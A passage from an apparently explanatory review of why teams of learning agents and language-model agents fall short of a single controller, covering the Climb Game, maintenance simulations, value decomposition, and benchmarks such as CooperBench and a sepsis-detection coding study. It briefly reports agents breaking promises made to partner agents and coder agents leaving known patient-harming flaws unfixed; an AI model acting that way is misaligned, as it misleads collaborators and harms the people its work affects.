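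2. While agent 1 plays C, agent 2 still tries other actions now and then. It finds that B pays 6, and switches.
3. Now that agent 2 plays B, agent 1 finds that B pays 7 while C pays 6. It switches too.
4. The team earns 7 and stays there. If either agent tries A alone, the payoff is −30.

If agent 2 mixes A and B, agent 1 does best with A only when agent 2 plays A more than about 77 per cent of the time. If agent 1 mixes them instead, agent 2 does best with A only when agent 1 plays A more than about 73 per cent of the time. Occasional random exploration almost never makes a partner play A that often. Researchers call the pair worth 11 a shadowed equilibrium because the penalties around it make it look bad to agents that explore separately.

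The information loss is zero here because the agents have nothing to observe and could agree on A beforehand. If they settle for 7, the learning loss is 36 per cent.

Seeing each other's actions helps agents surprisingly little. Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that observed their partner's choices and learned a value for every pair of actions. These agents still judged their own actions by how often the partner had chosen each of its actions in the past, so they drifted in much the same way. Agents did better when they explored more optimistically, giving extra weight to what an action could earn if the partner cooperated. In a related game with two best pairs worth 10 each and a penalty of −10, two versions of this rule reached a best pair every time. A third version ignored the partner's past choices and did poorly, because the agents couldn't coordinate on one of the two best pairs.

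A critic that sees both actions doesn't solve the problem either. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the Climb Game to show that central and local critics push the agents in the same direction on average. The central critic can learn that the action pair A, A gives a reward of 11, but each actor still changes only its own action, and the partner's current behaviour determines whether that change raises the reward.

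Bhustali and colleagues tested nine algorithms on the game, with 30 training runs each. Each run repeated the game 25 times, as in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), so the maximum total was 275. The two algorithms that chose both actions together consistently reached 275. The others mostly ended at 175 or less, with only a few outliers reaching 275. The game is still a standard test for new methods, and *QSIM* (2026) notes that many algorithms either fail to stabilise at the best pair of actions or get stuck at a safer one.

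### Nine algorithms on the maintenance system

The same nine algorithms also learned to run the four-part maintenance system described at the beginning. Each agent received the probabilities that its own part was undamaged, badly damaged or failed, based on its own actions and inspections.

| Algorithms | What each choice is based on | How they choose |
|---|---|---|
| DDQN, JAC | All four parts | One network chooses all four actions together |
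| DCMAC | All four parts | Separate choice for each part |
| IACC, MAPPO, VDN, QMIX | Own part only, after centralised training | Separate choice for each part |
| IAC, IPPO | Own part only, after fully separate training | Separate choice for each part |

Bhustali and colleagues trained each algorithm ten times for 2.5 million time steps, or 20 million for MAPPO and IPPO, which need fresh experience for every update. They tested each run at 11 points during training, with 100,000 simulations per test, and kept the best result. The central reference is the best policy their planning software found in 48 hours.

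They count the seven algorithms with separate choices as decentralised, including DCMAC. The next table averages the best run of each algorithm.

| Working parts needed | Cost of the central reference | Excess cost, joint choice | Excess cost, separate choices | Separate choices, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 747.54 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 303.93 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 138.59 | 4.1 | 7.8 | 5.6% |
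| 1 | 50.41 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 10.3% |

The percentage gap rises steadily with redundancy, from 0.3 per cent when all four parts must work to 10.3 per cent when only one must. The 6.3 per cent gap given earlier for the one-part system is for the best separate agents, which were trained with IACC. The percentage rises partly because the reference cost it is measured against falls as redundancy increases. In absolute cost, the gap is largest when two parts must work.

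The comparison with DDQN and JAC, which choose jointly, is more informative. When three or four parts are needed, these two lose slightly more than the separate agents do, so the separate agents' loss there is probably ordinary training error. The separate agents lose 3.7 units more than the joint methods when two parts are needed, and 4.7 more when one part is enough. Redundancy therefore makes separate learning harder, even after allowing for how hard each system is to learn.

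These figures use the best of ten runs, which makes unreliable algorithms look better than they are. In the most redundant system, the median run costs 16 per cent more than the central reference, averaged across the seven algorithms. Two of the ten IAC runs ended with costs above 222, more than four times the reference. IAC learns partly from stored experience, which can be out of date or contain many poor choices. Even so, the best run of every algorithm beats the best fixed rule for inspection and repair, which costs 70.19.

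The pattern also appears in systems with two or three parts, and in a four-part system with half the breakdown cost and no fixed charge for intervening. It recurred when the researchers reran three of the algorithms from a separate software library with its default settings. An earlier study by Bhustali and Andriotis found that redundancy can hinder coordination in five-part systems, but it had no near-optimal central plan for comparison.

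### Why redundancy makes coordination harder

Suppose agent 1's part in the two-part machine has failed, and part 2 will be working with probability $w$. If the machine needs both parts, a repair by agent 1 gains $10w - 1$ on average. If the machine needs only one part, the repair gains $10(1-w) - 1$ on average.

When both parts are needed, agent 1 should repair whenever $w$ is above 0.1. Any reasonably diligent partner meets that condition, so agent 1 can ignore the details of what agent 2 does. When one part is enough, agent 1 should repair only if $w$ is below 0.9. A maintained part could easily be above or below that threshold, so redundancy raises the interaction by making agent 1's best action depend on how well agent 2 maintains its part.

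The quadratic formula gets the direction right but doesn't predict the 10.3 per cent. For four equally coupled agents with independent facts, it gives a share lost of $3q^2/(1+2q)$, which rises with $q$ when $q$ is positive. The parts in the simulation do wear independently, but the measured gaps include learning loss, and the formula covers only information loss. It also assumes a payoff with a single peak. When one part is enough, the central plan maintains parts 1 and 2 and lets the two most expensive parts fail, which resembles the server example with $q$ above 1, a case the formula doesn't cover.

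### How much of the gap is missing information

DCMAC helps separate the causes of lost performance because its agents have no information loss. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a central solution splits easily into separate policies when all agents observe the same information, because each agent can work out the best joint action and carry out its own part. Yet DCMAC costs 6.8 per cent more than the central reference when one part is enough, and all of that excess is learning loss.

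DCMAC's best run maintains only part 2, while the better central policies maintain parts 1 and 2. JAC, which chooses all four actions together, can make the same mistake. Six of its ten runs cost between 50.89 and 51.78, but the other four cost about 53.8. The worst of these maintains only part 2, and the other three probably do too, judging by their costs. All ten DCMAC runs cost between 53.83 and 54.16, so choosing the actions separately seems to have made an occasional mistake a regular one. DCMAC's policy network is also much smaller than JAC's, with 1,868 parameters instead of 10,257, which may account for some of the difference. But DCMAC also settles for 7 every time in the Climb Game, where network size is a less likely explanation because there are no inputs to process.

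The best IACC policy limits how large the information loss can be. Its agents see only their own parts, yet its cost is 53.58, slightly lower than DCMAC's. Both agents repair every five steps, agent 1 starting at step 7 and agent 2 at step 4. Neither sees a clock, but because they never inspect, each agent's estimate of its part's condition changes in a fixed way and reaches the repair threshold at regular intervals. This schedule makes each agent predictable to the other, and their repairs never coincide.

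One divided policy has a cost of 53.58, so the cost of the decentralised optimum is at most that. The six algorithms with local information have an average cost of 55.88, so at least 2.3 of their 5.5 units of excess cost are learning loss. The other 3.2 could be information loss, learning loss or a mixture.

Splitting the rest would require computing the exact decentralised optimum for the same systems. An optimum close to 50.4 would mean that the team needs better training, while one close to 53.6 would mean that it needs to share its inspection results. The two-part version would be a good place to start because it has only nine states and, at the discount factor of 0.8, rewards after the first 20 steps carry about 1 per cent of the weight. The methods of Koops and colleagues can probably handle a problem of that size.

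*Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) lists near-exact optima for small test problems next to the results of two learning algorithms, which allows this comparison. In Dec-Tiger over ten steps, the best divided policy scores 15.18, while the learners score −0.78 and −1.30. With immediate sharing, the score would be about 60 if it keeps growing at the rate given earlier. The information loss is then about 45 and the learning loss about 16, so better training alone would recover roughly a quarter of the shortfall.

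The learning loss in Dec-Tiger grows quickly with the horizon. Over 100 steps, the best divided policy scores 170.91, while the learners score −184.71 and −165.42. A team that only listened would score −200. On another problem, Recycling, the learners score 31.48 out of a possible 31.86 over ten steps, a learning loss of about 1 per cent. The experiments were short, with three runs per algorithm and an hour on one processor core, so longer training might well reduce the losses.

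### When each agent gets its own score

Value decomposition is a popular answer to the credit assignment problem. The training program learns a separate score $Q_i$ for each agent's actions and combines the scores into an estimate of the team's value. In value decomposition networks (VDN), the estimate is simply the sum,

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = Q_1(h_1, a_1) + \dots + Q_M(h_M, a_M).$$

After training, each agent picks its highest-scoring action, and together these choices maximise the sum of the scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a sum can't represent many tasks in which the value of one agent's action depends on another's. QMIX replaces the sum with a more flexible function that is monotone, meaning that the team estimate never falls when one agent's score rises. This still allows the agents to choose separately.

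Redundancy violates this condition. When both parts of the two-part machine have failed, a repair by agent 2 is valuable if agent 1 does nothing and wasteful if agent 1 also repairs. No single score for "repair" can reflect both cases. The table shows the closest fit of each kind when the training data contain all four pairs of actions equally often.

| | Neither repairs | One repairs | Both repair |
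|---|---|---|---|
| One part is enough: true payoff | −10 | −1 | −2 |
| Closest sum (VDN) | −7.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| Closest monotone function (QMIX) | −10 | −1.33 | −1.33 |
| Both parts are needed: true payoff | −10 | −11 | −2 |
| Closest sum (VDN) | −12.5 | −8.5 | −4.5 |
| Closest monotone function (QMIX) | −10.67 | −10.67 | −2 |

With VDN, each agent's score for repairing is 4 higher than its score for doing nothing in both machines. Both agents therefore repair, which is right for the machine that needs both parts but wasteful for the redundant machine, which needs only one. QMIX can't distinguish one repair from two in the redundant machine. Bhustali and colleagues prove the general result for any repair costs that are small compared with the breakdown cost.

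The conclusion that neither method can represent the best joint action in a redundant system is too strong. VDN could give agent 1 a higher score for repairing than for doing nothing, and agent 2 the reverse, and the agents would then act correctly. Whether VDN learns these scores depends on the data. When the agents explore independently, agent 2 learns to leave the repair to agent 1 only if agent 1 already repairs in more than 90 per cent of the samples, and a team that starts by acting at random is far below that share.

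The measured results mostly fit. VDN and QMIX have the lowest costs of all nine algorithms when three or four parts are needed. When one part is enough, VDN's best run costs 15.4 per cent more than the central reference and QMIX's costs 12.5 per cent more, both much worse than IACC. The exception is QMIX when two parts are needed, where it has a lower cost than any other algorithm in which the agents choose separately. In the Climb Game, the best VDN run values the pair A, A at −8.95 instead of 11 and never earns more than 6 per round.

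Researchers have relaxed QMIX's condition in several ways. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026) describes two earlier methods, QTRAN and QPLEX, that represent a wider range of team values while keeping the separate choices consistent. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) removes the condition altogether. The estimate of team value can then take any form, but the structure no longer guarantees that the agents' separate best choices make up the best joint choice. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats poor stable solutions as an open problem for this family of methods.

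A more flexible estimate doesn't always help in practice. *IMP-MARL* (2023) tested QPLEX and QMIX on simulated maintenance systems with up to 100 agents. QPLEX, the more flexible method, achieved results similar to QMIX's and was slightly less stable.

### Rewarding randomness, and some contrary results

Zhang and colleagues instead propose giving the agents a bonus for acting randomly. A large enough bonus smooths out the separate peaks, and the learners reach the single remaining optimum. In the game with payoffs of 2 and 1, a bonus weight of 0.75 is enough. Each agent then chooses the better action about 91 per cent of the time, and the team's average payoff is 1.66 instead of 2. Reducing the bonus gradually would bring that average close to 2.

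This probably wouldn't work in the Climb Game. Claus and Boutilier's agents also started out almost random and became steadily less so, and they moved towards C because of the random phase. Zhang and colleagues describe the bonus as a remedy but not a universal fix, because their guarantee requires it to be strong.

Extra information can make learned performance worse. One set of experiments simulated lines of 8 to 64 maintenance units, each with its own agent, and varied how many neighbours each agent's critic could see. The critic had to summarise what it saw in 16 numbers. The average reward per agent was 0.676 when the critic saw one neighbour on each side, but 0.392 when it saw three. With 32 numbers, the difference disappeared, so the smaller critic had probably been unable to use the extra information.

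*IMP-MARL* found that centrally trained agents with local information did better than a central learner in most of the small systems where it tested both. The central learner had to choose among every combination of actions, and five parts already give 243 combinations. The result doesn't contradict the idea that separate control loses performance, because it shows that the central learner had a large learning loss of its own. *IMP-MARL* has no optimal policy to measure either one against. Fully separate Q-learners did worse than the centrally trained agents in every environment, especially with many agents, which is what we would expect if credit assignment is the main difficulty.

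*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) reports an even smaller difference. Seven agents with separate dynamics had to meet one shared constraint, and a common penalty weight determined how strictly each agent respected it. The system's cost was only about 0.09 per cent higher when the agents worked out the weight among themselves than when a central program set it. But both versions used the same trained policies, so the comparison doesn't measure any loss from learning separately. The small gap is also consistent with the earlier result that when agents share one capacity, broadcasting a single total removes the whole information loss.

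## Whether messages between language-model agents recover the loss

The trained agents in the previous section could not send each other messages. Agents built on large language models can write to each other in plain English, so in principle they can share any information they have.

Team theory predicts that language-model agents will have no information loss if they all send each other everything they have observed before any of them acts, and the messages are accurate, immediate and free. Each agent then knows as much as a single controller would, as DCMAC's agents did in the maintenance system. If a team that can communicate this way still performs worse than a single controller, the agents must have left something important out of their messages or failed to use what they received, both of which count as learning loss.

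Real messages have length limits and fixed formats. An analyst can treat these constraints as part of the information structure and recompute the decentralised optimum, which then lies between its value without messages and the centralised optimum. Experimenters usually compare the team with one copy of the same model that has all the facts, if they fit in its context window. That copy also makes mistakes, so its performance is only a stand-in for the centralised optimum.

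### Accurate reports that settle nothing

Suppose one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. The order and the delivery are independent, and each is equally likely to be either type. If each agent reports the probability that they match, both correctly report 50 per cent whatever they have seen, so the team still can't tell whether the delivery was right. If the agents sent the connector types instead, the team could compare them and find out.

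Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give a formula for this kind of loss. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $S$ the information that all agents share, $U$ their private evidence, and $P^*$ the exact probabilities that they would report. A prediction is penalised by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The lowest achievable average penalty is then the entropy $H$ of the outcome given the available information, and the reporting loss is

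$$\Delta_P = H(Y \mid S, P^*) - H(Y \mid S, U) = I(Y; U \mid S, P^*).$$

The last expression is the average information about the outcome that the private evidence contains but the reports omit. A team whose members may exchange only probabilities loses this much information. In the connector example, the loss is $\log 2 - 0$, or 0.693 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A better model can't reduce this loss, because the formula already assumes perfect reports and a perfect reader.

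Sometimes agents need to share only their probabilities, not their readings. Suppose a shared inspection puts the odds that a machine is faulty at 3 to 1, and three agents each have a private sensor that is right 70 per cent of the time. If all three sensors indicate a fault, each agent multiplies the odds by 7/3 and reports 7 to 1. Multiplying the three reports gives 343 to 1, which counts the shared inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the two extra counts and gives about 38 to 1, the same odds that someone with all the readings would calculate. The method works because the sensors' errors are independent.

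Chu and Shen also tested a larger connector task, in which the product must meet the order's capacity and temperature requirements as well. Reports combined in this way gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases with each of three open-weight models. When a fixed rule forwarded the specifications themselves, a language-model reader got all 60 right.

A better way of combining the reports would not have helped much. An order and a product are compatible in only 18 of the 64 combinations, so always answering "incompatible" is right in 46 of them, or 72 per cent. The reports give some information about capacity and temperature but none about whether the connectors match, so the probability of compatibility given the reports never exceeds one half. No rule that uses only the reports can therefore be right in more than 46 of 64 cases on average.

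Chu and Shen tested the formula at intermediate values by giving each of two agents a noisy sensor reading and one digit of a two-digit binary code. Whether the two digits are equal gives a further clue about the state, but neither digit means anything alone. The table shows six of their nine settings, with Qwen3.5-27B as the model.

| How often the sensors are right | How often the clue is wrong | Predicted loss (nats) | Measured loss (nats) |
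|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| 70% | 10% | 0.275 | 0.290 |
| 70% | 2% | 0.457 | 0.457 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.541 | 0.541 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.693 | 0.693 |

In the other three settings, a reader with all the facts faces the same uncertainty in each, but the predicted loss ranges from 0.074 to 0.393 nats. The measured losses also follow the predictions in these settings, so differences in task difficulty alone do not explain the agreement. Across all nine settings, the predicted and measured losses differ by at most 0.020 nats.

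Results for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, didn't match the prediction. In six of the nine settings, its team did better by exchanging probabilities than by exchanging facts. When given all the facts, the model gave invalid answers in 19 of 288 cases, and each invalid answer carried a large penalty.

### Equally short reports can leave different amounts of work

Two reports can be equally short and accurate but differ in how much they help. Suppose two providers must offer the same appointment slot, out of 100 numbered 00 to 99, and a specialist for each provider may report one digit of that provider's slot. Either digit narrows that provider's slot to ten possibilities. If both specialists report the first digit and the digits match, ten slots are still possible, and a coordinator who can ask a provider about only one slot at a time may need ten questions. If one specialist reports the first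 digit and the other reports the last, only one slot fits both reports, and two questions are enough to check it.

This is a special case of a theorem by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. They study coordinators that can go back to the original records before committing to a plan. In their opening example, a service centre can handle eleven of twelve appointments itself and needs an outside provider for the other one, which can be any of the twelve. Each appointment has its own record and its own specialist, who may send one yes-or-no answer.

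Suppose an appointment has either no outside provider, with probability 40 per cent, or exactly one of six providers, each with probability 10 per cent. The coordinator must name the provider or establish that there is none. Their formula gives the following results.

| What the specialists report | Chance of finishing without reading a record | Expected number of records read |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve: is one particular provider available? | 72% | 0.51 |
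| All twelve: is any provider available? | about 0% | 1.00 |
| Ten answer the first question, two the second | 65% | 0.39 |

If all twelve specialists answer the first question, there is a 28 per cent chance that they all say no. The coordinator then has to search the records, and reads 1.8 of them on average. If all twelve answer the second question, at least one almost certainly says yes, but the coordinator must still read that record to get a name. In the mixed team, the two specialists who answer the second question usually show where to look when the other ten find nothing.

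A designer who judged the reports by how often the coordinator can answer at once would choose the first row, which requires more reading later. The best plan gives the specialists different instructions even though they are identical. None of them could work out its role from its own record, so someone has to assign the roles beforehand. Team theory assumes that all policies are designed together, which includes assigning these roles.

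Ao and colleagues also tested whether a second opinion helps. A language model planned eight assignments from the specialists' reports and got five right. A reviewer given the same reports also got five right. A reviewer with access to the records as well got all eight right, after reading 2.25 more records on average. Eight cases are few, but the researchers checked that every decision made from the reports alone had the lowest possible chance of error. The three failures therefore resulted from information missing from the reports, and more thought about the same reports could not have prevented them.

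### Failures after the facts have arrived

Agents can communicate with fewer bits when the one that needs a fact can ask for it. In another task by Chu and Shen, one agent has a manual with a yes-or-no entry for each of 64 error codes, and another knows which code has come up. If only the agent with the manual can send messages, it has to send about 64 bits to cover every possible code. If the other agent can ask first, it needs only six bits to name the code, and the answer takes one more.

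The experiment used manuals with 16 or 64 entries and a limit of 64 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Both Qwen models answered all 100 cases when the agents could ask first, and 74 when a fixed rule sent as many entries as would fit. The limit mattered only because the original format used more tokens than necessary. When a more compact code fit even the 64-entry manual into about 30 tokens, asking first brought no advantage.

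With 1,024 entries, the compact manual still fitted into 256 tokens. The reader received all of it, together with the question, and answered 22 of 25 cases correctly. Chu and Shen repeated the test with identical messages but let the reader reason for up to 32,768 tokens instead of 4,096, and it answered all 25 correctly. So the three errors in the first test were learning loss, because the reader had the information but too few tokens to work through it.

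Other failures began with the sender. Gemma, a smaller model from Google, left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges, usually by sending an empty message. The answer was correct in all 16 cases where the reader received both the question and the right entry.

Some failures that look like poor teamwork come from the rules of the conversation. When agents running Qwen3.5-27B took turns discussing the connector task, they got 53 of 60 cases right instead of all 60. The first speaker had three relevant facts, but its instructions let it send at most two, and the order's temperature requirement was missing from 40 of the 60 conversations. When each sender was allowed to send more, the agents chose the right facts by themselves and made no errors.

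### Splitting facts from real documents

In what psychologists call a hidden profile, the facts that everyone in a group knows point to a poor choice, while the facts known only to single members together point to a better one. Such groups tend to discuss what they already share and often miss the better choice. Chu and Shen report results from HiddenBench, a version of this test for language models by Yuxuan Li, Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado. Across 15 models, accuracy was 30.1 per cent when the facts were divided among a group of agents, against 80.7 per cent when a single agent had them all.

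Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, built a similar test from real contracts, regulations, company filings, medical papers and software. They start with a question that has a known answer and look for passages that support it. A model checks that the passages together are enough to establish the answer, and that removing any one of them leaves it uncertain. The researchers then divide the remaining facts among the participants. In a tax problem, for example, one participant knows only that George received $5,012, and others know the rules that apply to the payment.

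One study tested eight language models on problems from 12 collections of documents. In each team, a coordinator chose who spoke, asked the questions and made the final decision. Teams whose members received one fact each had a success rate 22.9 percentage points lower than a single model with all the facts. When the members instead had to find their facts in longer documents, the success rate fell by a further 19.9 points.

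Park and colleagues say that each gap measures the combined effect of several changes, so neither isolates the information loss. The first gap mixes the effect of limits on the messages between team members with the effect of badly chosen messages. The coordinator also decides after a conversation, while the single model reads the facts directly. The choice of problems favours the single model, because the test included only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once with all the facts, and teams faced no similar requirement.

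Team theory explains even less of the second gap. It assumes that an agent with a contract knows everything in it, so a team with the full documents should do at least as well as one with extracts. Extracts do provide a little extra information, because an agent that receives a single fact also learns that the fact matters, which helps when messages must be short. But most of the 19.9 points probably come from finding and recognising the right passage, which the theory leaves out.

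Message length explains part of the shortfall. On 53 legal problems with full documents, GPT-5.5 succeeded 55.3 per cent of the time with a limit of 32 tokens per message and 78.6 per cent with a limit of 128. Much of this difference of about 23 points was presumably due to information loss. Raising the limit to 256 brought no further gain, so longer messages would not fix the remaining failures.

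Asking questions helps less when the coordinator has too little information to choose them well. On finance problems, Park and colleagues sometimes gave one participant all the facts but one. The coordinator nearly always called on the right people, but its questions were so narrow that this participant often left out some of its facts. Teams whose members spoke in turn beat coordinated teams by 31 points in this setup, compared with 18 when each member had one fact. Replacing the coordinator's question with "It is your turn to contribute" removed the extra disadvantage.

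Messages can also do harm. In the tax problems, some participants had none of the needed facts. When Park and colleagues gave these participants source documents to read, the participants still sent messages, and the team's success rate fell from about 70 to 22 per cent. The researchers then deleted only those messages and asked for the final decision again, and success rose from 21 to 69 per cent. The decision makers had received the useful messages all along but had failed to ignore the others.

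Training can improve how agents communicate. Park and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and rewarded it only for the quality of the team's final decision. On commercial contracts, the average score rose from 12 to 22 per cent, and the coordinator learned to question every participant. This gain may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same problems to choose the best version of the model. On merger agreements, which were not in the training data, the coordinator still questioned every participant, but the score rose only from 5.1 to 5.6 per cent.

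Results were more encouraging in finance, where agents that had practised one type of problem in teams of two or three also improved in teams of four, from 25.5 to 40.8 per cent. Their conversations didn't contain measurably more of the needed facts, however. Part of the improvement may have come from the trained teams reaching a final decision more often.

### Two agents building one program

Programming tasks can test coordination without using a model to judge the result. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents must add different features to the same codebase. The features are compatible, but the agents often have to change the same parts of the code. They work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

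Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 per cent of tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent that built both features. On 46 of the tasks, adding more agents lowered the success rate from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four.

The lack of a channel can't explain much of this loss, because each agent could have sent its partner the full description of its feature in the first message. The agents used up to a fifth of their steps for messages, but their success rate was not significantly different from that of pairs that couldn't communicate. The messages did reduce clashes between edits to the same lines. When an agent sent a plan in its first message, 29 per cent of attempts ended in such a clash, compared with 51 per cent otherwise. In one case, two agents carefully agreed on who would edit which lines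 but never discussed the values that their code should use, and the merged program failed its tests.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and looked for the cause of each failure. In 42 per cent, one agent clearly explained what it was doing, but the other didn't take this into account. In 32 per cent, an agent didn't do what it had promised. Only the remaining 26 per cent were breakdowns in communication itself, such as unanswered questions. The broken promises also violate the theory's assumption that messages are accurate, since a message about a plan is accurate only if the agent follows the plan.

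These results come from models of 2025. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, report newer scores.

| Model and tasks | One agent builds both features | Two equal partners | Team with a lead agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, all 652 tasks | 55.5% | 50.5% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.5, 469 tasks left after an audit | 66.3% | 59.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 47 tasks | 55% | 28% | – |

With GPT-5.5, equal partners score only 5 points below the single agent, and a team with a lead agent scores above it. With Claude Opus 4.6, two partners still succeed only half as often as one agent. The GPT-5.5 partners worked in a newer setting that included the version-control tool git, so the smaller gap may not be due entirely to the model.

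The audit found that 183 tasks had unfair tests. In one, a setting is called "compress" in the instructions, but the test checks for "compression". Removing these tasks raises every score, but the partners still score lower than the single agent.

Du and colleagues also show that organisation can recover the loss. Their system, Relic, lets agents turn repeated problems into binding rules, such as a required review before anyone changes a shared interface. With Relic, pairs of agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 solved 28 of the 47 tasks, compared with 13 for ordinary pairs and 26 for a single agent. Relic also gives the agents a common main copy of the code, so the rules alone don't account for the improvement. In all these tests the agents work towards one combined result. The drop can be steeper when they serve different users with clashing requests. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination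 and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 62 to 16 per cent in that situation.

### When nobody checks the whole system

An agent can also fail to look for a fact that it could easily have found. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. It can't do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set have sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95 per cent target, brings the average to $1,445.

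One experiment compared a sepsis-detection program written by a single agent with one that a manager agent divided among eight coders. The coders had written instructions from the manager and a shared folder, but could not message each other. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Across the two tasks, the gap did not consistently grow or shrink as models became more capable.

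The coders could have run the finished program on the training data in the shared folder and seen that it missed patients. Coders in teams did this less often than single agents. When they did notice a problem, they were also less likely to repair it, because it lay outside their own module. Averaged over the five models, the single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the cases. The difference fell to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

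That calculation is only suggestive. A language model labelled the transcripts and knew how each run had ended, which may have biased its labels. On the recommender task, the same behaviour explained part of the gap consistently for only one model. The researchers' interventions are better evidence. Giving one coder responsibility for the safety of the whole system added an average of 26 percentage points to the share of sepsis cases caught, and adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32. A group chat and mutual reviews didn't reliably help.

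The two-part machine had the same problem when two firms each assumed that the other's agent would do the repairs. In both cases, someone has to decide which agent does the job, and sending more messages is not the obvious remedy. The sepsis teams' overall loss is less clear, because a program that treats fewer patients also costs less, and the task has no rule for weighing patients treated against cost. Part of the apparent loss may come from the teams choosing a different balance between them.

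### Which failures the theory predicted

Team theory predicted the losses that came from the form of the messages. Before running any model, an analyst can calculate how much performance is lost when agents report probabilities, when the manual holder has to speak first, and when two specialists report the same digit. The theory also explains why a reviewer with no new facts did not help a planner that already made the best use of the reports it received.

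Team theory did not predict that idle participants would ruin a decision, that an agent would overlook a fact in its own document, or that a partner would ignore a clear message. These results don't contradict its theorems, which describe the best policies, because the agents didn't follow those policies. But on ordinary documents and code, such failures seem to account for much of the measured shortfall.

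To tell the two kinds apart, one can give the final decision maker every fact and run it again. In the connector discussions, this corrected every error, so the agents needed better messages. The reader of the 1,024-entry manual already had every fact and needed more reasoning instead. The sepsis teams are harder to test this way because nobody had looked for the missing fact.

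## Agents built separately or given different goals

Most of the agents described so far had one designer, who built them together for one purpose, as team theory assumes. A team reaches its decentralised optimum only if someone chooses all the policies together, the agents share the same probabilities and goal, and the partners stay the same. Deployed systems often don't meet these conditions, because different companies supply the components, update them on their own schedules and answer to different customers. The additional performance lost as a result is called the design mismatch.

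### Two good agents that make a poor team

In the example of two servers with one power supply, with an interaction of $q = 0.9$ and a correlation of $r = 0.9$ between their loads, a single controller earns 2.00. Separate agents built together by one designer earn 1.10, and each sets its speed to 0.55 times its own load.

Now suppose two firms supply one agent each, and each firm designs its agent for a server that has the power supply to itself. The best rule is then $a_i = m_i$. When the two agents run together, the team earns

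$$2 + 2 - 1 - 1 - 2qr = 2 - 2qr = 0.38.$$

The share lost rises from 45 to 81 per cent, although the agents have the same information and the same goal as before. The servers tend to be busy at the same time, so the agents speed up together and strain the supply.

Agents that ignore each other lose a share $q^2$ of the centralised optimum whatever the correlation between the loads, whereas a well-designed team loses less when the loads are correlated. If the loads are independent, $a_i = m_i$ is the team's best rule, so agents designed separately do as well as a well-designed team.

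The next table shows what the team earns when the firms make different assumptions about each other.

| How the firms design | Agent 1 multiplies its load by | Agent 2 multiplies its load by | Team payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Firm 2 knows firm 1's rule and adapts to it | 1 | 0.19 | 1.04 |
| Each firm wrongly expects the other to use $a_i = m_i$ | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
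| Each firm ignores the other | 1 | 1 | 0.38 |

One firm can recover most of the loss by publishing its rule and keeping it fixed while the other firm adapts. But if both firms try to accommodate each other without communicating, both agents hold back and much of the power goes unused.

### What a designer can guarantee without the other models

In 2010 Langbort and Delvenne asked how much performance a system can lose in the worst case when its controllers are designed separately. Farokhi, Langbort and Johansson (2011), in *Optimal Structured Static State-Feedback Control Design with Limited Model Information*, extended that answer to a wider class of systems. They give several reasons why a designer may not have the full model. Competing companies in a supply chain may keep their models private. A chemical plant may have thousands of local controllers, and engineers don't want to retune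 all of them whenever one part changes. Manufacturers design standard modules before they know where anyone will use them.

The systems follow the equation

$$x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k),$$

where $x$ lists the states of all the subsystems and $u$ lists the controls. The cost is the sum of the squares of all later states and all controls. Each designer knows how the other subsystems affect its own, but not how they affect each other or how its own subsystem affects them. While the system runs, each controller can see the state of every subsystem that affects it, so the agents lack information only at the design stage.

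Farokhi and colleagues judge a design method $\Gamma$ by its competitive ratio,

$$r(\Gamma) = \sup_P \frac{J_P(\Gamma)}{J_P(K^*)}.$$

The competitive ratio of a design method is its cost divided by the cost of the best controller that a designer with the full model could build, in the worst case over all possible systems $P$. In deadbeat control, each controller acts to cancel, in a single step, everything about to disturb its own subsystem. This method's competitive ratio is $1 + 1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the least effect that a unit of control can have in any subsystem. At $\epsilon = 1$, which is Langbort and Delvenne's case, separate design at most doubles the cost. The factor is 5 at $\epsilon = 0.5$ and 101 at $\epsilon = 0.1$.

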